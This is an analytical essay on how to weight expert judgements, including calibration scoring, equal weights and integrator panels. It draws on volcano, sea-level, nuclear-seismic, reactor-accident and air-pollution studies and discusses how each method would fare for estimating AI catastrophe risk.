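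After a scientific meeting in December 1997, the advice became more directly useful for planning. *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat* (Baxter, Woo and Pomonis, 1998), written for the governments of Montserrat and the United Kingdom, estimated the probability of deaths under various scenarios. Later assessments compared the danger with that from hurricanes and earthquakes and estimated how far it would fall if the authorities moved the edge of the exclusion zone. According to Aspinall, most of these later assessments relied on the elicitations.

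The best-documented decision came in 2007. On 8 January, part of the lava dome collapsed and sent hot flows down the Belham Valley towards inhabited areas. The volcano observatory asked the scientific advisory committee for an interim assessment. Computer models simulated how far future flows might reach, the experts estimated how often such flows would occur, and a further simulation combined these to estimate the risk of death for people in each zone. Donovan and Oppenheimer report that the February analysis prompted officials to evacuate one zone. Residents returned in July, after the dome had stopped growing.

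The weights influenced only one of the inputs to that decision. According to Donovan and Oppenheimer, the calculated risk rose because the scientists had adopted better flow models, not because the volcano had changed. The committee also warned in its report that the risk figures depended heavily on where it drew the line between zones. Neither Donovan and Oppenheimer nor Aspinall says what result equal weighting would have given, so their accounts don't show whether calibration weighting changed who had to leave.

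Residents rarely argued about technical matters such as weights. Some complained that one house was inside the line and the house next door was outside it, or called the evacuations false because the flows had not destroyed the empty houses. A group of residents took the governor to court during an earlier evacuation, which lasted from October 2002 to July 2003. One local official remembered hearing that a sideways blast was very likely and pointed out that it had never happened. Scientists at the observatory felt that politicians hid behind them and let them take the blame.

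This casts some doubt on the hope that a formal method will shield experts from politics. The method gave the scientists a record they could defend and probably reduced public quarrelling, but it also let officials cite scientific authority for unpopular decisions. A British official told the researchers that the committee was good at working out "the hard numbers", although those numbers depended on judgements about lines, models and weights.

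### A scorecard for the volcano panel

Montserrat has something that studies of AI catastrophe lack, a long list of real target questions with known answers. A typical one asked how likely it was that the next significant development within a year would be the return of flowing lava. In that case, the panel gave a median of 34.1 percent, with a range from 6.3 to 66.1 percent. Aspinall (2013), in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, scored 110 of the panel's forecasts with the Brier skill score:

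Skill = 1 − (squared error of the forecast) / (squared error of a reference forecast)

The reference is usually how often the event has happened in the past. Suppose it was 50 percent for the lava question. If no lava came, the panel's squared error would be 0.341², or 0.116, against 0.25 for the reference, and its skill would be 0.53. If lava did come, the panel's squared error would be 0.434 and its skill −0.74. So for a single event, the score is positive whenever the panel was even slightly closer to the truth than the reference.

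Eighty-four of the 110 forecasts had positive skill. So did 61 of the 75 that Aspinall classed as critical to people's lives, or 81 percent (his slides give 83). He notes that the 14 failures in this group include some life-threatening scenarios, and concludes that the panel was being cautious. That may be sensible in a crisis, but the classical model's scoring requires forecasters to simply state what they believe, and a forecaster who exaggerates a danger to be safe isn't doing that.

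This is decent evidence that the panel knew something about the volcano, but much weaker evidence for the weights, because the scorecard doesn't include the forecasts that equal weighting would have produced. Aspinall also graded his own panel, and forecasts about one volcano over 16 years are far from independent of each other. His slides list as unresolved whether the facilitator or the client should choose the seed questions, and whether to use optimised weights, weights that keep a minimum number of experts, or equal weights.

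### Two estimates of melting ice

Climate scientists were less willing to take part. Aspinall's slides quote a 2005 study in which Nigel Arnell and colleagues asked experts how likely rapid climate change was, and a high proportion refused to answer. Many preferred to wait for better computer simulations. But existing ice-sheet simulations omitted or poorly represented some of the processes that could make the ice break up quickly, so someone's judgement was still needed.

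Aspinall and the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber asked just over a dozen specialists how much Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level, and weighted the answers with the classical model. They published the results in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets* (2013). In 2018, Bamber, Aspinall, Cooke and two others repeated the exercise with 22 experts, at one workshop in the United States and one in Europe, and published the results as *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). The analysts gave no weight to experts with very low calibration scores.

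| Contribution of the ice sheets by 2100 | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 study | 29 cm | 84 cm |
| 2019 study, 2°C of warming | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 2019 study, 5°C of warming | 51 cm | 178 cm |

The second study concluded that experts had become less certain and widened their ranges since the IPCC's 2013 report, largely because new research had suggested more ways for the ice to collapse. Nothing had happened in the meantime that could show which panel was closer to the truth.

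### The dispute over the 84 centimetres

Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal, Dutch climate researchers, reanalysed the first panel's data in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* (2015). They objected that Bamber and Aspinall had said little about how strongly the experts disagreed. They used a method that showed this disagreement and was less sensitive to outliers, and obtained a high-end estimate of 53 centimetres instead of 84. The middle half of expert opinion ranged from 38 to 77 centimetres.

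The same answers can support such different figures, as an invented example shows. Suppose three experts give a 1 percent chance that the ice will add more than 84 centimetres, and a fourth gives 20 percent. The equally weighted average is 5.75 percent, so the pooled 95th percentile is above 84 centimetres, although three of the four experts put theirs well below it. An analyst who reports the typical expert's 95th percentile will give a much lower number. Calibration weights can raise or lower the average, depending on which experts they favour.

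The complaint about hidden disagreement therefore applies to any single pooled distribution, including an equally weighted one. Calibration weighting can make the problem worse, because the views of experts given no weight drop out of the result, and the remaining experts may agree more than the field does.

De Vries and van de Wal's other main objection was to the fitted distributions. The experts had given only a few percentiles, so the analysts had to choose a shape for each distribution and a minimum value themselves, and the final estimate was sensitive to both. Changing the experts' weights would not solve this problem.

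It also would not settle how to add the ice sheets' contributions together. If three contributions each have a 5 percent chance of being extremely high, the chance that all three are extremely high is 5 percent if they always rise and fall together, but one in 8,000 if they are independent. The 2019 study included questions for its experts about this dependence.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke defended their analysis in a 2016 commentary in the same journal, and de Vries and van de Wal published a short response. Cooke's general view is that analysts should combine the experts' whole distributions before taking an estimate from them. He told Nane and Hanea that averaging the experts' medians gives markedly larger errors than taking the median of their combined distribution. This is a good argument about central estimates in studies whose answers are known, but it is less helpful in the ice-sheet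 dispute, which was about the 95th percentile of a quantity that nobody will measure until 2100.

An analyst's other choices may matter more to a regulator than the weights. The gap between 53 and 84 centimetres came from different ways of summarising and fitting one panel's answers. An estimate of the damage from AI accidents, which would have a long upper tail, would be at least as sensitive to such choices.

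### How the IPCC used the second panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, based its 2013 sea-level projections on models of physical processes rather than expert elicitation. Its fifth assessment gave a likely rise of 52 to 98 centimetres by 2100 under the highest emissions, and added that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise the total by up to several tenths of a metre. Cooke was a lead author of that assessment's chapter on risk and uncertainty, but he didn't work on the sea-level projections.

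The sixth assessment gave expert judgement a limited role. For very high emissions, its main projection in 2021 was a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100. A second projection, labelled "low confidence", drew on the 2019 panel and on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. This raised the upper end of the likely range to 160 centimetres. The report told governments that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. Robert Kopp, one of the 2019 study's authors, was also a lead author of the sea-level chapter, so the chapter's use of the panel was not an entirely independent endorsement.

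American federal agencies used the panel's numbers in this indirect form when they issued sea-level scenarios for coastal planning in 2022. They used the IPCC's projections, including the low-confidence ones, to judge the likelihood of their higher scenarios, which reach 1.5 and 2 metres by 2100. It would be hard to show that the panel made any particular sea wall taller, because its estimates reach planners already combined with models and other evidence.

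The IPCC's arrangement has some merit for AI. The IPCC used the weighted panel to inform a warning about bad outcomes, labelled the warning to show how far readers should trust it, and did not replace the main estimate with the panel's. But that main estimate came from physical models. An AI panel's figure could end up with no such estimate to compare it with, which would make it harder for readers to see how much the figure depends on judgement.

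### When the answers arrive

The advisory committee on Montserrat met about every six months, and its scientists could see what the volcano had done since the last meeting, so a bad mistake would have shown before long. Officials could also let people return when the danger fell. The seed questions, written in a hurry in 1995, mattered less as the record of real forecasts grew. An organiser could in principle have replaced them with the panel's own past forecasts, which are much closer to the target questions.

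The ice-sheet panels gave estimates for a date when most of their members will be dead. Their 2050 estimates will allow a partial check, but the processes that worry experts most may not have started by then. A forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 has the same problem, whereas forecasts of next year's AI-related cyberattacks could be checked much sooner, like those for the Montserrat volcano.

Quick feedback can also expose an error that no weighting would have corrected. Aspinall's slides describe a panel on XMRV, a virus that some researchers had linked to chronic fatigue syndrome and that health authorities feared might spread through donated blood. The experts answered 17 seed questions, two of which the analysts dropped as ambiguous. The weighted panel then estimated that the virus infected one in 279 American adults, with a range from one in 12 to one in 305,500. The group considered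 its estimates reasonable. Other researchers soon found that the virus had arisen in a laboratory and contaminated the samples, and in December 2011 the journal *Science* retracted the paper that had first raised the concern. The panel had been asked how common the infection was, and its range excluded the possibility that nobody had it.

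## Nuclear and air-pollution studies that declined to weight experts

The Montserrat and ice-sheet analysts weighted experts by their test scores. Official studies of earthquakes near American nuclear plants, of reactor accidents and of deaths from air pollution did not, although their experts also disagreed.

Even the people who developed calibration weighting accept that it doesn't suit every study. In *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, Cooke and Goossens describe three possible aims for a study. A census records the spread of opinion in a field, and a political consensus gives each interested group an equal say. In a rational consensus, which they prefer, everyone accepts a method before seeing its result, and the method must test the experts against data. Cooke and Goossens advise settling for a census or a political consensus if nobody can find relevant seed questions.

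### Two estimates of earthquake hazard

The designers of a nuclear plant need to know how often and how hard the ground at the site will shake. In the eastern United States, large earthquakes are so rare that scientists don't fully understand what causes them, and experts interpret the few data differently. Two studies from 1989 were designed to account for this uncertainty. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covered all 69 sites east of the Rocky Mountains where nuclear plants were operating. Its analysts questioned experts individually about where earthquakes would start and how strongly the ground would move, then combined the answers. The Electric Power Research Institute covered most of the same sites, but put its earthquake-source experts into teams and left the ground-motion estimates to its own analysts, who combined several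 models.

For most sites, the two studies' mean estimates of the hazard differed significantly, but their medians were much closer. The differences affected policy, and several follow-up studies failed to explain them fully. In 1993, the commission, the institute and the US Department of Energy set up a seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that such studies differed mainly in how they gathered and combined judgements, rather than in their earth science. The committee didn't try to decide which of the two studies was right.

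### One expert can dominate under equal weights

Suppose five experts estimate the yearly chance that shaking at a plant will exceed what the plant was built for. Four say 1 in 100,000 and the fifth says 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the equally weighted mean is about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth expert accounts for 96 percent of it. Two studies of the same site could have similar medians and very different means if only one included an expert like the fifth.

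The committee warned that equal weighting in some earlier studies had let one indefensibly high answer outweigh all the others. It thought even the outlying expert would not have called the result representative of the field. It designed its new procedure largely to deal with this problem.

*Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) describes an expert who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the damage scale, would occur throughout the north-eastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this person a fifth of the influence. If the panel, perhaps including the outlier, agreed that only one specialist in a hundred would take such a view seriously, the committee would allow a weight of one in a hundred. In the example above, that would reduce the mean from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000.

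To count as an outlier, an expert must be far from the rest of the panel and unable to support the estimate with data or reasoning that the others find solid. The committee saw little point in reducing the weight of someone whose estimate is unusually low, because a low estimate barely affects the mean. If the fifth expert had said 1 in 10 million, the mean would have been about 1 in 125,000. Adjustments for outliers will therefore nearly always lower the risk estimate. On an AI panel, an extreme sceptic would keep full weight, while an extremely worried expert would have to persuade the others or lose most of theirs.

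### Representing the informed community

A weight of one in a hundred makes sense only because the committee treated the panel as a sample of the informed scientific community and wanted the final distribution to represent that whole community, including its disagreements. By "informed" it meant people who had the right training and knew the specific problem in depth.

The committee gave this work to a technical integrator, a person or small team who reviews the evidence, consults scientists and takes responsibility for the result. For the most complex disputes, the integrator also recruits a panel and leads its discussions. Panel members first evaluate all the competing models and give their own estimates. They then estimate what the wider community would conclude given the same information and chance to discuss it.

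Experts must be willing to consider every credible theory, and those who insist on one may have to leave. The committee cites a study of Yucca Mountain, Nevada, in which the rules allowed organisers to consider removing anyone who promoted a single model to the exclusion of all others. A similar rule could remove some risk theorists from an AI panel. Under the committee's procedure, a removed theorist could still present the argument as an invited proponent, but the remaining members would decide how much it counted.

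The committee considered equal weights fair if the experts were equally credible, shared each other's evidence to the same extent and together made up an unbiased sample of the field. It expected thorough discussion to bring about these conditions in most cases. It objected to studies that chose equal weights at the start and never checked whether they were appropriate.

The results of two trial workshops on ground motion were somewhat encouraging. Experts disagreed when they had to choose a single model, but gave remarkably similar weights when they could spread them across all the models. However, the committee was judging its own workshops, and its experts had common data and models to discuss. By contrast, in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI, the two sides studied and argued for eight weeks and hardly changed their estimates.

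Deciding who belongs to the informed community would also be harder for AI. On the ten-member panel with nine estimates of 0.1 percent and one of 30 percent, equal weights gave 3.1 percent. If the worried member's view is weighted to represent one specialist in a hundred, the pooled risk falls to 0.4 percent. But about a quarter of the machine-learning researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey put the risk at 25 percent or higher, and giving the worried member's view a weight of one quarter would raise the pooled risk to 7.6 percent. An integrator's choice of community could therefore change the answer by a factor of 19, even if no expert were scored.

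The survey can't settle the matter either, because the committee wanted the view that people would hold after studying and discussing the evidence. Panel members would have to guess that view, and their guesses may be biased. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, strong believers in AI risk expected other people's estimates to be higher than they were.

### Judgement in place of a formula

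Budnitz and colleagues accept that formulas have advantages, since anyone can check the logic and a formula can deal separately with matters such as how far the experts' information overlaps. But they object that the available formulas are not advanced enough to include every factor that matters. Some experts in earlier studies had also found the combining step a "black box". In the committee's own workshops, many ground-motion experts thought that the right weight for a model depended on the earthquake's size and distance, so it could not be a fixed number. These objections were not aimed at calibration scores in particular, and the committee names Cooke's 1991 book among the works it built on.

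When fixed weights seem artificial, the integrator may "weigh" the arguments instead. In the committee's example, two experts disagree because one finds a piece of evidence convincing and the other thinks it irrelevant. After studying their reasons, the integrator decides that the evidence probably doesn't matter at very low values of the quantity in question but can't be dismissed at moderate ones. The integrator then draws a combined curve to match, shows it to both experts, considers their objections and publishes the result with the original curves and the reasons for the change.

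This approach uses the experts' reasons, which the classical model ignores, but it depends heavily on the integrator. The committee says integrators should not act as "super-experts" with the final word on scientific merit, but the one in the example comes close to doing so by ruling on the disputed evidence. Two careful integrators could draw different curves from the same interviews. Cooke and Goossens want competent reviewers to be able to reproduce a study's result, but here reviewers could do so only if they shared the integrator's judgement.

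Many people can challenge the result before it is final. Panel members see the combined estimate and can object to it, and independent reviewers follow the work as it proceeds. The regulator also has a say because, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains in its later guidance, American siting rules require an analysis of the uncertainty in a plant's earthquake estimates. Outsiders get the documents, but they can't test the integrator's judgement by changing a weight and recalculating. In return, they know who is responsible. The committee had found that earlier studies spread responsibility so vaguely among experts, analysts and sponsors that sometimes nobody was clearly accountable for the final numbers.

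The full procedure is also expensive. A review by the National Academies predicted that almost nobody would use it except for major critical facilities. The commission has kept it in use in its own field, and Ake, Munson and colleagues have since updated the guidance. For AI, the cost would be small compared with what companies spend on a single large model. Finding an integrator whom laboratories and their critics both trust would probably be harder than paying for the procedure.

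### Equal weights for reactor accidents

In the 1990s, the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission jointly studied how much harm a reactor accident might cause. Expert panels estimated how radioactive material would spread through the air, settle on the ground, pass through soil and animals, and affect people's health. They also answered seed questions, so analysts could combine their estimates using either equal or calibration weights. A separate 1995 report covered the performance-weighted results for dispersion and deposition.

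Cooke and Goossens give the scores of both combinations for seven panels:

| Panel | Experts | Seeds | Calibration score, equal weights | Calibration score, performance weights | Information score, equal weights | Information score, performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion in the air | 8 | 23 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| Dry deposition | 8 | 14 | 0.001 | 0.52 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
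| Wet deposition (by rain) | 7 | 19 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Transfer through animals | 7 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.78 | 2.70 |
| Transfer through soil | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Radiation dose inside the body | 8 | 55 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Early health effects | 9 | 15 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The joint studies nevertheless used equal weights. Cooke and Goossens explain this as a political consensus, in which organisers recruit the same number of experts from each stakeholder group and weight them all equally. On the dry deposition and animal panels, optimised weights would have given all the weight to one expert, which would have defeated the purpose of balancing the groups, however well that expert had scored.

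The loss of accuracy from equal weighting is less clear than the table suggests. Equal weighting had a calibration score above 0.05 on four panels, and by Hanea and Nane's rule, differences between scores in that range mean little. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights when the combination is acceptably calibrated. Weighting the experts made a large difference only for dry and wet deposition. In the dry-deposition study, 13 of the 14 measured values were above the equally weighted median, so the panel as a whole tended strongly to underestimate.

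Even those two gains may be exaggerated, because the analysts chose the weights using the same seeds on which they then scored the result. The measurements for dry deposition also didn't match the exact conditions under study. Weighting didn't help on the soil panel, where every expert did badly. Cooke and Goossens reanalysed the answers and could suggest no better explanation than a small panel and bad luck. The National Radiological Protection Board, a British body, had picked both the experts and the seed questions for the soil panel.

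Performance weighting made the combined ranges on the seed questions narrower in six of the seven panels and wider in the wet deposition panel. But these scores don't measure how far the two methods differed on the target questions, so a regulator can't use them to work out whether changing the weights would have altered the predicted number of deaths by 5 percent or by a factor of five.

According to the European Commission, every expert explained their answers in writing, and the published reports reproduce the explanations. The studies in the Delft collection name their experts but don't say publicly who gave which answer, so readers can dispute an argument but can't tell who made it. Anyone who dislikes the equal weights can get the anonymised answers and try others, and researchers have since tried weights based on how often the experts' work was cited. Equal weighting therefore reduced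 clarity very little, because the formula was simple and readers could still examine the alternative.

Anyone setting up an AI panel with balanced representation would have to decide which groups deserve seats. If half the members share the invented generalist's estimate of 0.12 percent and half share the fast-change expert's 20 percent, equal weights give 10.1 percent. Adding an equally large third group that agrees with the generalist lowers this to 6.7 percent, and adding one that agrees with the fast-change expert raises it to 13.4 percent. The dispute would then be about seats rather than seed questions, and more people would understand it.

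### Twelve separate estimates of deaths from fine particles

Fine particles are pollution particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Preventing deaths makes up so much of the benefit of many American air-quality rules that an error in the estimated number of deaths prevented can change the case for a rule. For years, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the margins of error in published health studies to express the uncertainty in this estimate. EPA reports that in 2002 a National Academy of Sciences panel questioned this practice, because such margins don't cover every reason a study might be wrong, and suggested asking experts as one remedy.

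EPA began with a pilot study of five experts in 2003 and 2004. Each expert gave a minimum, a maximum and five percentiles for the effect on deaths of each of several changes in pollution. EPA published each expert's answers separately and also combined them with equal weights.

EPA (2004) reports that some reviewers objected to combining the experts' distributions, and that one of them, Chris Frey, argued at length that this averaged out the experts' opinions instead of capturing them. In a hypothetical case, one expert thinks a given cut in pollution would reduce deaths by 0 to 0.2 percent, and another thinks by 1.0 to 1.4 percent. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 0.5 to 0.8 percent, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities would keep two separate peaks, but a reader who saw only the mean would still see a value that neither expert believed.

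For the full study in 2006, the agency's contractor interviewed 12 experts selected through peer nominations. Each expert gave a distribution, and this time the agency did not combine them. The pilot's reviewers had objected to averaging, which was a good reason to keep the distributions separate, and much the same objection would have applied to calibration weights. *Expert judgment on the mortality impact of ambient fine particulate matter* reports that the experts' answers suggested potentially larger reductions in deaths than the agency's usual analyses, with wider uncertainty.

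Separate estimates are enough when they all lead to the same decision. Suppose a rule costs $3 billion a year and officials value each prevented death at $8 million, so the rule is worth its cost if it prevents at least 375 deaths a year. If the 12 experts' estimates run from 400 to 1,600, all of them support the rule and nobody has to decide which expert to trust. If the rule costs $8 billion, it must prevent 1,000 deaths, and the experts may split. The agency could report how many experts were on each side, but that is close to giving them equal weight.

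People who need a single distribution will make one themselves. *Uncertainty in the Cost-Effectiveness of Federal Air Quality Regulations* (Krutilla, Good and Graham, 2015) combined the 12 experts' judgements to estimate the cost-effectiveness of nine of the agency's rules. This was a legitimate, published use of the study, but it shows that the agency had left the task of combining the answers to its readers, who could each do it differently.

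Those readers were well placed to challenge the result because they could see how much the experts disagreed and how a conclusion changed from one expert to another. The agency also had outside scientists examine the study before its release, and *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) summarises the comments of six reviewers. The drawback was that the agency gave no official answer to how many deaths a rule would prevent, so an opponent could quote the lowest of the study's 12 estimates and a supporter the highest.

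Calibration weights would have been feasible. In a different panel on fine particles, included in the Delft collection, six experts answered 12 seed questions. Equal weights scored 0.65 for calibration and performance weights 0.58, which is no real difference, but performance weights produced a more informative distribution. On that evidence, weighting would have made the agency's estimate look more precise without noticeably improving its calibration.

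Fine particles are also an easier case for separate reporting than AI catastrophe, because all the experts were estimating the effect of something researchers had measured many times. If an AI licensing law were justified only when the chance of catastrophe exceeded 1 percent, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration would reject it, since they put the chance at 0.12 percent, and the concerned group, who put it at 20 percent, would accept it. Publishing both numbers would describe the dispute honestly, but officials would still have to choose between them.

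Official advisers have sometimes supported the classical model. According to Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, the National Academies recommended it in 2017 for work on the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Like an AI risk estimate, that figure depends on events far in the future and on how people will respond to them. But the recommendation applied to particular inputs to the calculation, and experts on climate and economic growth have long series of measurements from which to write seed questions.

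## Whether weighting AI experts by calibration is legitimate

When the National Academies recommended the classical model, they noted that a performance-weighted average "usually outperforms the simple average" (quoted in Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*). This is a claim about accuracy, but an official who used calibration weights to justify an AI law would also owe the people bound by it a reason to accept a procedure in which one expert may count a hundred times as much as another. Accuracy alone doesn't provide that reason, since a secret committee of excellent forecasters can be accurate without anyone having a reason to obey it.

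### Testing the weights on held-out questions

The simplest way to test calibration weights is to score the combined estimate on the seed questions. Across 33 studies completed between 2006 and March 2015, Colson and Cooke found that calibration weighting beat equal weighting on this test in all but one. But the analysts had used those same questions to set the weights. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen asked whether the advantage would hold on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights. If experts differ only by luck, the lucky ones get more weight, and the combined estimate does well on the seed questions but no better than equal weighting on new ones.

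A study of what ship-borne invasive species had cost the Great Lakes shows how much the measured benefit of performance weighting can depend on the test. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water costs, and performance weighting gave all the weight to two of them. The calibration score was 0.044 with equal weights and 0.93 with performance weights, and on the score that combines calibration with information, performance weights did roughly 14 times better. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on about 80 percent of the seed questions and scored the combination on the rest, the advantage shrank to 2 percent. Some of that drop occurred because two or three held-out questions are too few to show a large difference in calibration, but the fourteenfold gain was plainly an exaggeration.

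In his own test, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and scored the experts' combined judgment on the removed question. Weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about 21 percent of the time. Lin and Cheng later found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference across 40.

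Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against weighting, and his example is convincing. One expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads and another gives it 20 percent. After five heads and five tails they deserve equal weight, so the pooled chance of tails is 50 percent. If the analyst removes one tail and tries to predict it from the other nine tosses, those tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pooled chance of tails falls to 32 percent. Removing a head likewise lowers the pooled chance of heads to 32 percent. Over all ten tosses, the combination gets about a hundredth of the likelihood it would have had with equal weights. The example also shows that such weights can be unstable, since removing a single toss changed their ratio fourfold.

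Colson and Cooke instead tried every way of holding out about a fifth of the seeds and averaged the scores. A study with ten seeds, for example, has 45 possible held-out pairs. Calibration weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the test to 49 studies, and calibration weighting did better in 42. Cooke invented the method and has an interest in its success, but the advantage is too consistent to dismiss as luck.

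Performance weights did better than equal weights overall because they gave narrower ranges, despite worse calibration. In the 49 studies, their average calibration score on held-out seed questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. But their distributions were much more informative, by a factor of about two in the original 33 studies. Someone budgeting for hospital beds may accept a little less calibration for a much narrower range. A regulator worried about AI catastrophe has less reason to, because the regulator's decision depends on improbable outcomes that a narrow range can leave out.

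Clemen also suggested judging each method by how close its median came to the truth, which is a fairer test because the classical model doesn't reward closeness. Weighting does well on this test too. Cooke and colleagues found that a plain average of the experts' medians had typical errors 1.58 times as large as those of the performance-weighted distribution and 1.29 times as large as those of the equally weighted distribution. More than half of the improvement over the plain average therefore came from pooling whole distributions, which doesn't require scoring the experts.

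### Real differences between experts, and what the tests leave out

Some critics doubt that experts differ in any lasting way. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling answers within each panel, so that an invented "expert" might have one real expert's answer to the first question and another's to the second. If experts differ only by luck, real panels should look like shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95 percent of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. They estimate that an analyst who declared the differences real in all 49 panels would be wrong about 11 times.

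All of these tests score performance on seed questions, not on the target questions. In their 2018 review, Colson and Cooke report that nobody had observed the answers to the target questions in any of the 33 studies, and that analysts had later obtained them for only two of the 45 older ones. One of the 33 was a panel on XMRV, a virus once supposed to cause chronic fatigue syndrome. Its weighted combination scored almost three times as well as equal weights on held-out seeds, one of the best results in the collection, but its estimate of how many Americans were infected excluded the true answer, which was zero. On the first ice-sheet panel, whose target was as distant as most AI questions, the weighted combination did about 12 percent worse than equal weights.

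Good average performance also doesn't show that the particular weights a regulator receives are right. For the 2018 ice-sheet panel, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16 seed questions. Eight of the 20 experts received weight at least once, and seven of those eight received all the weight for some choices and none for others. They conclude that such tests validate the method but "not a specific PW combination", meaning a specific set of performance weights.

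An analyst could test an AI panel more severely by holding out a whole subject instead of a random handful of questions. On the invented panel, weighting by the benchmark and revenue questions would give nearly all the weight to the fast-change expert, who scored 0.006 on the questions about accidents and growth. Random splits within either set would never reveal this failure. If a real panel passed, that would be some evidence that skill carries over from one part of the AI question to another, though not that it carries over to catastrophe.

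### Cooke's four principles

Cooke also defends the procedure itself. He wants expert judgement to meet the standards of scientific data. Research Outreach's *Structured expert judgment using the Classical Method* (2021) lists his four principles as accountability, neutrality, fairness and empirical control.

Accountability, in Cooke's sense, means that competent reviewers can inspect the data and reproduce the result. An AI panel could do this well by publishing its questions, answers and code, although engineers at AI companies might be unable to reveal what their forecasts are based on. But reproducing a number doesn't explain it. If a developer asks why the official risk is 19.9 percent, the weights show only that the expert who said 20 percent did well on questions about benchmarks. A legislator might reasonably want an explanation based on AI itself rather than on the expert's record.

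Empirical control means checking experts against observations. Cooke and Goossens thought expert judgement was unnecessary for the speed of light, which anyone can measure, and useless for the behaviour of a god, on which nobody has relevant expertise. Colson and Cooke explain that the ideal target is something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which researchers could measure in principle and for which they have related measurements from other animals. AI catastrophe is somewhere between the toxicity of a new substance and the behaviour of a god. Researchers have plenty of measurements of what AI systems can do, but hardly any of what happens when a system becomes able to overpower its owners. Counting past deaths doesn't provide the missing evidence. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend in deaths caused by AI would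 probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe current technology and not the future systems people fear.

Fairness means not judging the experts before they have been tested. Calibration weighting improves most here on ordinary practice, which judges experts by reputation. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another tracked experience and publications but not performance. On an AI panel, though, an organiser can often still prejudge the experts by choosing the questions. Most prominent AI experts have published their views, so anyone who has read them can guess who will do well on questions about revenue and who will do well on questions about unemployment.

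Neutrality means that the method should encourage experts to say what they believe and should not bias the result. The model's scoring rule rewards honesty, but only over many questions and only on the seeds. AI experts can easily tell that a question about December's best coding score is a seed and that a question about 2100 is the target. Someone who wanted a strict law could answer the seeds honestly, get a high weight and then exaggerate the risk, and someone who opposed the law could use the same method to understate it. Experts on other panels could also cheat this way, but few of them have campaigned in public over the answer.

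The formula gives the same score to any experts with the same pattern of hits and misses, but it doesn't determine which seed questions to ask. That choice can favor some experts even when all of them are honest. On the invented panel, it moved the pooled risk from 0.26 to 19.9 percent. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that reviewers and officials will reject the weights if they don't believe the seeds indicate skill at the target question.

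### Weighting, averaging or keeping the schools apart

Officials already weight experts, usually by fame, seniority or access. People who favour weighting by demonstrated accuracy can argue that a test at least makes influence depend on something an outsider can check. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that people should be slower to believe someone who calls AI progress hype if its pace has repeatedly surprised that person. It adds that forecasters can be useful even when an event has few precedents. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34 percent chance in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February.

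Some direct evidence also suggests that good forecasters stay good. In the IARPA tournament, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues put their own team's best forecasters from the previous year into one group without telling them (*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*). The group beat the others, and Cooke's weights improved its forecasts slightly further, although neither difference was statistically significant. But those questions resolved within about a year, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and any particular view of the long-run risk.

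Hanea and colleagues prefer performance weights, but they concede that nobody has to defend equal weights, that everyone understands them, and that they let all the experts feel they have contributed equally. Bolger and Rowe, two critics of performance weighting, argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. Cooke and colleagues reply that equal weighting assumes there are no such differences, and that their shuffling test refutes this assumption. That may be a fair reply to Bolger and Rowe, but people can choose equal weights for other reasons, just as democracies give citizens equal votes without assuming that they know equally much about trade policy.

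An accountable integrator, as in the American earthquake studies, suits people who want reasons as well as a number. But unless both camps trusted the integrator, one side would see the integrator's judgement as its opponents' opinion made official.

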